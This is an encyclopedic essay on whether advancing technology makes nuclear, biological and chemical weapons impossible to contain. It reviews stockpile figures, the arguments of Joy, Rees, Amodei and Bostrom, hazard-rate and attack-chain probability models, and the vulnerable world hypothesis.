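# Whether advancing technology makes weapons of mass destruction impossible to contain

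## Weapons of mass destruction and what it means to contain them

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Since 1945 governments have tried to stop them from spreading, partly by guarding the necessary materials and know-how and partly by giving states less reason to want them. Meanwhile, science and industry have made many of the relevant skills and tools cheaper and more common. People have long asked whether this trend must eventually defeat every attempt at control. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, observed that the basic technologies behind all three kinds of weapon date from the two world wars, and that such weapons give small nations, and even groups within nations, a power to kill that few countries could otherwise have.

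The term "weapons of mass destruction" is used loosely. A United Nations commission first defined it in 1948 to cover atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and anything invented later with a comparable effect. In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, Carus (2012) counted more than 40 definitions with some official standing, most of them variations on five. American prosecutors have even used the term in charges over pipe bombs. In arms control it usually means only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, each of which has stayed scarce for different reasons.

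### What has limited access to each class

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to at most 5 percent for most power reactors and usually to over 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it from the spent fuel. In *Concluding Observations*, the arms-control scholar Harris counts 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants and fewer than ten that supply the technology to others.

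Fissile material is hard to obtain even though a lot of it exists. An appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook, estimates the world's stock at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium. All except a few tonnes of that uranium is in states that already have nuclear weapons. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, the physicist Panofsky (1998) argued that tight control of weapons and fissile material was the only technical means of preventing nuclear terrorism.

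Biological weapons are living disease agents that someone releases on purpose. They are hard to contain by controlling the raw material. The security scholar Enemark (2011) points out in *Farewell to WMD* that nearly all the agents occur in nature and in laboratories around the world, and they move in quantities too small to track the way inspectors track uranium. The skill needed to use them has done more to limit these weapons, because agents can die after release, weather alters their effect, and victims fall ill only after a delay. Harris accepts that advances in biology make it easier and cheaper to create dangerous pathogens, but argues that turning one into an effective weapon remains much harder than most people believe.

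Much of this difficulty comes from the need for tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. A technician who has kept cell cultures alive for years will often succeed where a newcomer with the same written protocol fails, and neither may be able to say why. The need for tacit knowledge slows the spread of a weapon, but people who have that knowledge take it with them when they move. Enemark describes the spread of biological weapons technology as overwhelmingly intangible, a matter of what individual scientists know and do, and concludes that attempts to control physical quantities of material are mostly misdirected.

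Chemical weapons are toxic compounds, and many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. Their usefulness is limited because an attacker needs a large quantity and must deliver it before wind, rain or heat weakens it. According to Enemark's figures, killing one soldier with gas in the First World War took more than a ton on average, and gas caused less than 1 percent of battle deaths. In 1998 the United States still had about 30,000 tons of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000. Chemical attacks can still be terrible. Iraq's 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which used both chemical and conventional munitions, killed up to 5,000 people. Yet firebombs, which count as conventional weapons, killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945.

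### Why the classes need separate treatment

Panofsky thought it misleading to call chemical weapons "weapons of mass destruction" and suggested "weapons of terror" instead. Enemark would drop the whole term. *In Defense of 'WMD'*, published in War on the Rocks, argues for keeping it because many treaties and policies treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from all others, and because the category gives governments a standard for judging new weapons such as drone swarms. This is a fair defence of a legal category, but the category does not help estimate how many people an attack would kill.

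Such estimates are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a one-megaton hydrogen bomb would kill between 570,000 and 1.9 million people in a city like Washington. Anthrax spores might kill up to three million in the conditions most favourable to the attacker. Ten times that weight of the nerve agent sarin would kill 8,000 at most. People have cited the comparison as proof that biological weapons rival nuclear ones. Enemark objects that the agency had no data from real attacks and itself called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". The real cases are few and much smaller. An accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military site in 1979 killed around 70 people. That does not refute the high estimate, since nobody was trying to kill a city, but little evidence supports it. There is direct evidence of what nuclear weapons can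 do to a city, since one bomb killed 68,000 people at Hiroshima.

Weapons of mass destruction differ most in whether they can spread from person to person, which only some biological agents can do. Anthrax is not contagious, so the number of victims depends on how much of it an attacker can make and spread, much as with a chemical weapon. Smallpox keeps spreading after its release, so the amount released does not limit the harm. If each case infects two more people and nothing interrupts the process, one infection leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round and about a million in the twentieth.

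Something usually interrupts the spread of disease. People stay at home, health services isolate patients and vaccinate, and some agents respond to treatment. Contagion also gives an attacker a reason to hesitate, because an epidemic does not stop at borders. *The Future of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Caves and Carus, 2021) concludes from the coronavirus that a pandemic is as likely to devastate an attacker's friends as its enemies. This risk restrains only attackers who have friends they want to protect.

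Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials lumped the classes together and spoke of a single threat from weapons of mass destruction. According to a 2004 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, this merged the high likelihood that Iraq had chemical weapons, a minor danger, with a nuclear danger for which there was no evidence. It is easy to make the same mistake about the future. If a trend puts nerve agents within reach of more people, it does not follow that more people will be able to enrich uranium.

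### The vocabulary of spread and control

Proliferation is the spread of these weapons, or of the ability to make them, to new states or groups. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, is an example. Specialists call the growth or improvement of existing arsenals "vertical proliferation," which is a separate matter.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and weapons uses. Uranium enrichment can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so any country with a civil nuclear industry has some capacity to produce fissile material. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, all under international safeguards and most stored in France and Britain.

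Some technologies are used throughout the economy. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, and electricity is the standard example. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of AI and weapons proliferation, Bajema and Zarka (2025) place AI in the same group. The distinction matters because the feasibility of controlling a dual-use item, and the burden controls place on everyone else, depend on how many other uses the item has (Office of Technology Assessment, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a companion to its 1993 study). A government can license the few companies that sell enrichment equipment, but it cannot control electricity in the same way.

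Measures against proliferation target either what people can get or what they want. Supply-side controls deny people materials, equipment or knowledge. The exporting countries in the Australia Group, for example, restrict sales of more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of laboratory and production equipment, and those in the Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly restrict sales of nuclear goods. Harris reports that in 2006 the US National Academy of Sciences ranked nuclear weapons as the most controllable and cyber weapons as the least, with biological weapons in between.

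Demand-side measures reduce the desire for weapons through alliances, norms or the settlement of disputes. An American promise to defend an ally is the clearest example, since a country that trusts the promise has less need for its own bomb. But Caves and Carus saw evidence that some states, as they came to doubt American protection, were considering nuclear weapons among their alternatives.

Bajema and Zarka complain that much of the work on AI and biological weapons dwells on what attackers could do and hardly asks what they would choose to do. In their reading of history, people with both the capability and the intent have been rare, and most groups have stuck with conventional weapons, which are easier to get and to control. Their evidence is largely the judgement of experts they surveyed and interviewed, who may be right about the past and still be wrong about what happens when the capability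 gets cheaper.

### Who holds nuclear weapons today

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from 12,241 a year earlier. The "usable" column below leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | First test | Usable warheads, January 2026 | All warheads, January 2025 | All warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
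| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,459 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,177 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 600 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | not established | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | | 9,745 | 12,241 | 12,187 |

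The total number of nuclear warheads is far below its Cold War peak of about 60,000, and it still falls each year only because Russia and the United States keep dismantling old ones. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025. Russia accounts for roughly 90 of these, and China, India and North Korea account for the rest. The actual increase may be smaller, because most of Russia's share reflects a revised estimate of what it already had. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the long decline in the total will probably reverse in the coming years, as dismantling slows and deployment speeds up.

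All these figures are estimates by outsiders, and governments are becoming more secretive. North Korea may have enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads, though it has probably assembled about 60. A country can also host nuclear bombs without being a nuclear power. The United States keeps roughly 100 to 120 bombs at air bases in European countries such as Belgium, Germany and Italy, but they remain in American custody.

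### Three ways for containment to fail

Containment means keeping weapons of mass destruction from any actor who is both able and willing to use them for mass killing. The nine governments in the table are able, so their arsenals are compatible with containment only as long as none of them is willing. This condition is in tension with nuclear deterrence, which consists of convincing others that one would be willing if provoked.

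People who predict that containment will fail may mean that more states will acquire the weapons. One country had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, so containment in this sense has failed repeatedly. The number has grown slowly, with one new nuclear state since 1998, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

The prediction may instead be that a small group will acquire a weapon. This too has already happened with chemical and biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. No group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon. Panofsky argued that unless a group obtained a finished one, it would need substantial technical infrastructure and skill, and could hardly hide the work without a state's support.

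The prediction may instead be that an attack will devastate civilization, which has never happened. Chemical weapons could not plausibly do this, and neither could one stolen nuclear bomb, though it might destroy the centre of a city. Only a contagious pathogen far worse than anything yet used as a weapon, or a large number of nuclear weapons, might do it. The United States and Russia already have that many, so a war between them could devastate civilization without any further proliferation.

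Each of these predictions needs its own evidence. If a tenth state acquired nuclear weapons, that would not show that a cult can build a bomb, nor would another poison attack on a subway show that civilization is in danger. Cheaper technology could make the first two kinds of failure common without making the third possible. A single advance in biology could also make the third more likely even if the number of nuclear states stayed at nine.

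## The argument that containment must eventually fail

People who expect containment to fail rarely have one particular weapon or enemy in mind. They start from a trend in technology and reason from five premises:

1. General progress in science and industry lowers the cost of making weapons of mass destruction.
2. Nobody can undo this progress or withhold it, because its civilian benefits are too large.
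3. The number of actors able to make the weapons therefore grows.
4. A small share of able actors is willing to use them for mass killing.
5. Controls and defences do not improve fast enough to make up for the growing number of able actors.

If all five hold for long enough, somebody succeeds. An insurer reasons in much the same way, without knowing which house will burn.

The premise about cost concerns general progress, which is harder to stop than weapons research. A government can close a weapons laboratory, but computers will keep getting cheaper and vaccine makers will keep buying better tools. *WMD in the Digital Age* (Natasha Bajema, 2018), a paper for the US National Defense University, describes biotechnology as becoming a branch of information technology, in which researchers store genomes in online databases and analyse them by computer. A file costs almost nothing to copy and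 does not pass through customs. Bajema contrasts this with the period after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, when physicists withheld findings about uranium from Germany and German researchers lost time on a slower approach. She doubts that university scientists could keep such a secret now, since their careers depend on publishing first. But she saw few direct links at the time between emerging technologies and weapons of mass destruction, so her paper is mostly a forecast. The forecast fits biology better than nuclear weapons, which require physical material such as enriched uranium.

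The claim that nobody can withhold the technology is true of whole fields. No society will give up biotechnology, because it produces vaccines and cancer drugs. A society may still be able to keep a particular machine, material or result from people who have no good reason to want it, as governments do with enrichment equipment. The claim is true of these items only when nobody can restrict them without losing the useful part of the technology.

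To be able to carry out an attack, an actor must complete every step, from getting the weapon to delivering it. If progress makes nine steps out of ten trivial and leaves the tenth as hard as ever, the number of able actors may hardly change. The argument requires only a tiny share of able actors to be willing, provided the number of able actors keeps growing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the few who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

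The premise about controls compares how fast controls and attackers' tools improve, and it is easy to assume the answer without evidence. General progress also helps police, customs officers and vaccine makers. If their work improves as fast as the attackers' tools, the conclusion can be false even if the other four premises are true.

How much the argument proves depends on who the actors are. For states, it implies that more of them will be able to build weapons, and perhaps that more will do so. Containment would then fail through proliferation, even if no attack followed. The number of capable states also cannot keep doubling, because there are only about 200 states. The argument fits small groups and individuals much better, because among billions of people some will have even a very rare motive. For them, it implies that a small group will eventually carry out a mass killing. It implies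 the collapse of civilization only if some weapon within a small group's reach is powerful enough to cause it, and only a contagious pathogen seems to be a candidate.

### How the argument developed

The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, gave the argument its best-known early form in a Wired magazine article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, so he spoke of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The products could also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. And companies were developing these technologies for profit, while governments had developed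 the older weapons in their own laboratories, where it was easier to keep secrets and to tell military work from civilian.

Joy feared the most severe kind of failure, human extinction, but his argument relies heavily on technologies that did not yet exist. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that would build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years. It had not happened by the end of 2020.

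Yet Joy did not think the outcome was inevitable. He rejected defensive shields as either unachievable or as dangerous as the things they would stop, and instead proposed "relinquishment", a agreement by humanity not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. This in effect denied the premise that nobody can withhold the technology. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which came before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But the precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the United States gave up the weapons without giving up the biology behind them. Joy partly conceded this, as he expected that verifying relinquishment in commercial industries would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and meet strong resistance.

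The cosmologist Martin Rees emphasized how many people could carry out an attack. According to The Spectator (2003), his book *Our Final Century* (2003) argued that the gravest new threats might come from individuals or small groups with advanced technology, and not primarily from governments. He put the odds that present civilization would survive the century at no better than 50-50, a figure that the diplomat Crispin Tickell quoted but doubted in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. In his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), Rees wrote that expertise in biology would be "accessible to millions" and that an attack would take no organized network, only someone with the mindset of an arsonist or a designer of computer viruses. He remarked of the world's "village idiots" that "even one could be too many".

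Rees also put a date on his prediction. According to The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, he bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. He later made a similar bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker for $400. According to UnHerd, that bet required a "bioterror or bioerror" to cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The coronavirus pandemic would count if it began with a laboratory accident. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, was still discussing whether it was time to decide a winner.

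The bet covers more than the five premises do, because it includes errors, which need no willing attacker. Even proof of a laboratory accident would therefore be little evidence of how many people want to commit mass murder. The bet's threshold is also far below the end of civilization, since a million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive. And if Rees lost, believers in the argument could answer that he had only got the date wrong. Any prediction that something will happen "eventually" has this weakness, because no observation by any particular year can refute it.

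The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed the idea as a joke about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. According to Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, his "Moore's law for mad science" is that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

Taken literally, the joke implies a growth rate for the number of people able to destroy the world. Suppose IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 across eight billion people. About 250,000 of them score above 160, and about 11 million score above 145. If the IQ needed to destroy the world starts at 160 and falls by one point every 18 months, it reaches 145 after 22.5 years. The number of people able to do it would double roughly every four years at first, and more slowly as the threshold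 nears the middle of the curve. IQ is a poor stand-in for laboratory skill or access to materials, so these figures should not be used as a forecast. But they illustrate how the number of able actors can grow quickly even when technology advances steadily, because when only people at the far end of a distribution can do something, a small fall in difficulty lets in many more.

The latest well-known version of this argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The essay quotes Joy at length and applies his worry to AI. Amodei had been warning about AI and biological weapons for years, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. His most useful addition to Joy's argument is a claim about who becomes able to cause mass destruction.

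According to Amodei, the ability and the motive to kill on a large scale have tended not to occur in the same person. Someone with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. He cites rare exceptions, including the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs for years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but lack the skill. Amodei fears that an AI system able to guide such a person patiently through a long process would break this pattern, and that if enough people have an easy method, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

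The best objection, in Amodei's view, is that people who could use such help may not want it. Biological attacks may infect the attacker, are hard to aim, and do not fit the military fantasies of many violent people. The months of work may also take more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei accepts these points but calls the lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because motives change and a motive to attack "only has to materialize once". He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he is concerned about the risk "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

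Most of the essay's discussion of misuse concerns a small group or one person carrying out an attack that causes millions of casualties. It discusses the collapse of civilization only in more speculative cases, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which a group of scientists warned against creating in 2024. Amodei also does not think failure is inevitable. He wants safeguards on AI models, legislation and better biological defences, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. Like Joy, he presents the argument as a description of what happens if nobody intervenes.

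### The hazard rate

"Added up" has an exact meaning. The hazard rate is the expected number of successful attacks per year at a given time:

hazard rate = able actors × attempts per able actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Summing the hazard rate over a period gives the total hazard, H, which is the number of successes to expect in that period. If attempts are independent of one another, then

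chance of at least one success = 1 − exp(−H)

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances that no attack succeeds in each short stretch of time. If a stretch has a small hazard h, that chance is about 1 − h, and the product over the whole period is exp(−H), where H is the total hazard. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − exp(−H), which is close to H when H is small, 63 percent when H is 1, and 95 percent when H is 3.

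Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 capable actors, that they make one attempt per million actor-years, and that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. The hazard rate is then 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year, or an average of one success per thousand years. Over 50 years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.05, and the chance of at least one success is about 5 percent.

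If the number of able actors doubles every five years, then after 50 years there are about ten million of them, H is 7.4, and the chance exceeds 99.9 percent. Most of the danger comes late. The chance is only 20 percent after 25 years and passes 50 percent in year 33, so a long quiet period would be weak evidence that the argument is wrong.

Then suppose controls and defences also improve, so that an attempt's chance of success halves every five years. The two trends cancel, the hazard rate stays at one per thousand years, and the 50-year risk returns to 5 percent.

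| Able actors | Chance that an attempt succeeds | At least one success in 25 years | In 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | 2.5% | 4.9% | certain |
| double every 5 years | constant | 20% | 99.9% | certain |
| double every 5 years | halves every 6 years | 3.3% | 9.0% | certain |
| double every 5 years | halves every 5 years | 2.5% | 4.9% | certain |
| double every 5 years | halves every 4 years | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

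In the bottom row, the first four premises all hold and the number of capable actors doubles forever, yet the chance of a successful attack never reaches 3 percent. A successful attack is certain in the long run only if the total hazard grows without limit, and that depends on how quickly controls improve.

Even where success is certain eventually, it may be very far off. With a constant hazard of one per thousand years, the odds of success only reach one half after 693 years. If the hazard instead starts at that level and falls to half of it after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 and so on, success becomes more likely than not only after about 52 million years. It is still certain, because the cumulative hazard grows without limit. For decisions made this century, the 50-year column matters far more than the last one.

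The number of actors cannot keep doubling for ever, since 10,000 actors doubling every five years would outnumber humanity within about a century. But unless something else changed, there would be hundreds of successful attacks a year by then.

The formula also assumes that the three factors are independent, but Amodei argues that ability and motive are linked. Suppose 10,000 newcomers join the 10,000 able actors in the example and are ten times as likely to make an attempt. The number of able actors only doubles, but the number of attempts is 11 times as high. If the newcomers also succeed only a tenth as often, the hazard rate merely doubles. The number of able people is therefore a poor guide to the danger without some idea of who they are. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should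 we be about AI biorisk?*, and biological attacks have remained extremely rare. That record is reassuring about people with doctorates, but it is much weaker evidence about people who might get the same skill from AI.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. With a 10 percent success rate, nine failures come before the first success on average. Governments investigate failed attacks and tighten the rules, which lowers the hazard afterward. But later attackers can also learn from failures or be inspired by them. The simple model leaves out both effects, and it is not obvious which is larger.

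### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

The physician John Sotos used nearly the same mathematics to ask why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2017), he supposes that a civilization contains E entities, whether people, groups or states, each with the means to end it. Each has the same yearly probability P of doing so, on purpose or by accident. The chance that the civilization survives for y years is

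C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and its median lifetime is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. The product E × P plays the part of the hazard rate, with the attempt rate and the chance of success folded together into P.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of 1,000 years, each leader must have less than a 0.035 percent chance per year of ending it. For biotechnology, he estimates how many people might be able to exploit a future technique. A search of PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 returned about 1.5 million author names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Sotos concludes that a few new inventions could quickly raise E to 10,000. If P is one in ten million, the risk of civilization ending would then reach 1 percent in about ten years and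 50 percent in about 700.

These inputs give one expected catastrophe per thousand years, the same as in the worked example. Sotos also models E growing by a fixed percentage each year. Growth of 1 percent a year cuts a median lifetime of 600 years to about 190. If E doubles every five years, a lifetime of 700 years falls to 33.

The mathematics is sound, but the inputs are very uncertain. Someone who has published five papers on genetic techniques is a long way from being able to end civilization, and Sotos himself says that far fewer people engineer organisms. His E of 10,000 depends on inventions that nobody had yet made. His P is a guess, and the median lifetime is inversely proportional to it. If P is one in a million, the median is 70 years, and if P is one in a hundred million, it is 7,000. His headline result for humanity, "decades to centuries", is an estimate based on inputs he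 considers plausible.

Sotos also assumes that the first use always ends civilization. A 2013 model by Cooper, which he cites, does not assume this. Cooper gave each of ten billion people a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and found that humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before its numbers fell below 4,000. With the same population and probability, Sotos's formula gives a median lifetime of six hours. The two models count different things as the end, but most of the gap must arise because people in Cooper's model survive an attack and multiply again, and a smaller population also has fewer attackers.

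Sotos also argues that his results are, if anything, optimistic, because letting P vary around its average would shorten the expected lifetime. This is true if P varies from person to person, since a single determined individual can be enough, but not if everyone shares the same P and its true value is unknown. Suppose E × P is equally likely to be zero or one in 500 a year, which averages one in 1,000. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 57 percent, compared with 37 percent using the average alone. Uncertainty about whether the danger is real therefore lowers the calculated probability of catastrophe, and it would also lower the 99.9 percent in the table.

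Sotos considers whether defences could catch up. An effective defence lowers E, perhaps to zero, but he expects the relief to be temporary because each defence would counter only one kind of attack. If a million different attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, civilization is exposed for a million years. His version of the premise that controls do not keep pace therefore depends on defences being specific. Some defences are broader, such as the air purification and better protective equipment that Amodei mentions, which would work against many airborne agents at once.

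### An attack as a chain of steps

The worked example assumed a 10 percent chance of success. One way to estimate that chance is to divide an attack into steps that must all succeed and multiply their probabilities. Abi Olvera does this for biological weapons in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If there are seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.5^7, or about 0.8 percent. Olvera infers that an unskilled attacker without very substantial resources would find it nearly impossible to complete the whole sequence, and that the odds would remain extremely low even if AI helped with some of the steps.

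By the same arithmetic, an attacker with a 90 percent chance at each of seven steps succeeds 48 percent of the time, 61 times as often as one with a 50 percent chance at each. Raising only three of the steps from 50 to 90 percent increases the overall chance from 0.8 to 4.6 percent. Olvera would still call that a poor prospect for any one attacker, but the hazard rate is proportional to the chance of success, so the expected number of successes across all attackers rises almost sixfold.

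Some steps in an attack are harder than others, and the hardest can limit the overall chance of success. If six steps each succeed 90 percent of the time and a seventh succeeds 1 percent of the time, the overall chance is about 0.5 percent. Making the six easy steps certain to succeed would only raise it to 1 percent. Olvera expects AI to help mostly with research and planning, while the physical work still depends on hands-on experience. If that is correct, even very large improvements in AI models' knowledge could leave the chance of a successful attack almost unchanged until something made the hardest step easier too.

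The steps are also not independent. A person who is good at one laboratory task is probably good at the next, and Olvera notes that experts do much better within their speciality. If half of all attackers succeed at each step 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, the average per step is still 50 percent, but 24 percent of attackers complete all seven steps. That is 30 times as many as multiplying the averages predicts, and nearly all of them come from the skilled half. Average skill is therefore a poor basis for judging the danger when attackers' abilities vary, because it badly understates how many will succeed.

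The simple chain also assumes that attackers get only one try at each step. If each try has a 50 percent chance of success, allowing three tries raises the chance of passing a step to 87.5 percent, and the chance of finishing all seven steps from 0.8 to 39 percent. Real attackers cannot always retry, because they may run out of money or materials, or may not realize that a step has failed. In Olvera's account, a group that skips its checks may discover a failure only several steps later.

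Retrying also takes time and gives the police more chances to notice. If attackers can repeat each step with a 50 percent chance of success as often as they like, but run a 5 percent risk of getting caught on every try, about half of them finish. If that risk is 20 percent, only 6 percent finish, even though the technical work is no harder.

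## Easy nukes and the vulnerable world hypothesis

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material. That difficulty comes from physics, not human design. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if the physics had been different. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

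### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's fictional version, he also realizes that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

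Szilard tries secrecy first. He can ask other physicists not to publish, as he did in real life, but they will want to know why. If he refuses to explain, few will listen, and if he explains, more people will know the secret. Meanwhile physics keeps advancing, and any inventive student becomes able to think of what took a genius in 1933.

Szilard then turns to Einstein, and together they convince President Roosevelt. The real government responded with the Manhattan Project, but the fictional one bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It can't explain why without giving away the secret. The physicists who lose their jobs now have a strong hint that their field contains something terrible, and some of them work out what it is. One tells a colleague because he wants to show off. Another publishes because he thinks the ban is wrong. Even if nobody in America talks, scientists abroad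 make the same discovery.

Secrecy is fragile because one person can end it. If 500 people know a secret and each independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. Bostrom gives the real example of The Progressive, an American magazine that decided in the late 1970s to publish hydrogen bomb secrets despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. He admits that the known cases may make secrecy look harder to keep than it is, since a successful suppression might never become public.

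The government could also try to ban the materials, and would probably have the political support to do so after a few cities were destroyed, but civilization cannot do without metal. Police could close glassworks and confiscate windows, but broken glass would remain for years, and people would hide batteries. Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious to destroy many cities. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors would live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and might be executed on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and generators.

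Controls fail in the story almost by definition, because it assumes that the ingredients are in every house, the recipe is simple and no defence exists. If the bomb had needed one rare metal, governments could have guarded the metal, as they now guard enriched uranium. The story does show how much real controls depend on having something scarce to guard.

The energy for a very violent explosion need not be expensive. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) shows that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 as electricity at wholesale prices. Expert intuition was also a poor guide. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, and he said of the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

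### What the hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities with which civilization is extremely likely to suffer devastation, unless the world has "sufficiently" left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

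- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
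- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because a disaster that didn't kill everyone could still be bad enough to justify drastic measures against it.

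The threshold is still very high by the standards of terrorism. Reaching 1.2 billion deaths would take 1,200 attacks that each killed a million people, the number in Rees's bet. Containment could therefore fail many times without making the hypothesis true. The hypothesis could also be true for reasons unrelated to weapons, since Bostrom counts ideas, ideologies and ways of organizing people as technologies.

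Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because it leaves open the possibility of changing the default condition in time.

### Ease and destructiveness

Bostrom classifies easy nukes as a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. He varies the scenario to find how destructive and easy to use a technology must be to qualify.

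| Scenario | What an attack takes | What it produces | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone, one afternoon at the kitchen sink | A portable thermonuclear bomb | Definitely |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | One bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not quite |
| Moderately easy "bio-doom" | Five semi-skilled people, one year | An agent that can kill billions from a single release | Yes |

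The moderately easy bomb and the moderately easy pathogen take the same effort to make. Most cities would probably escape the bomb, although a well-funded group such as Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years if the pathogen were possible, because one success anywhere would be enough to destroy it.

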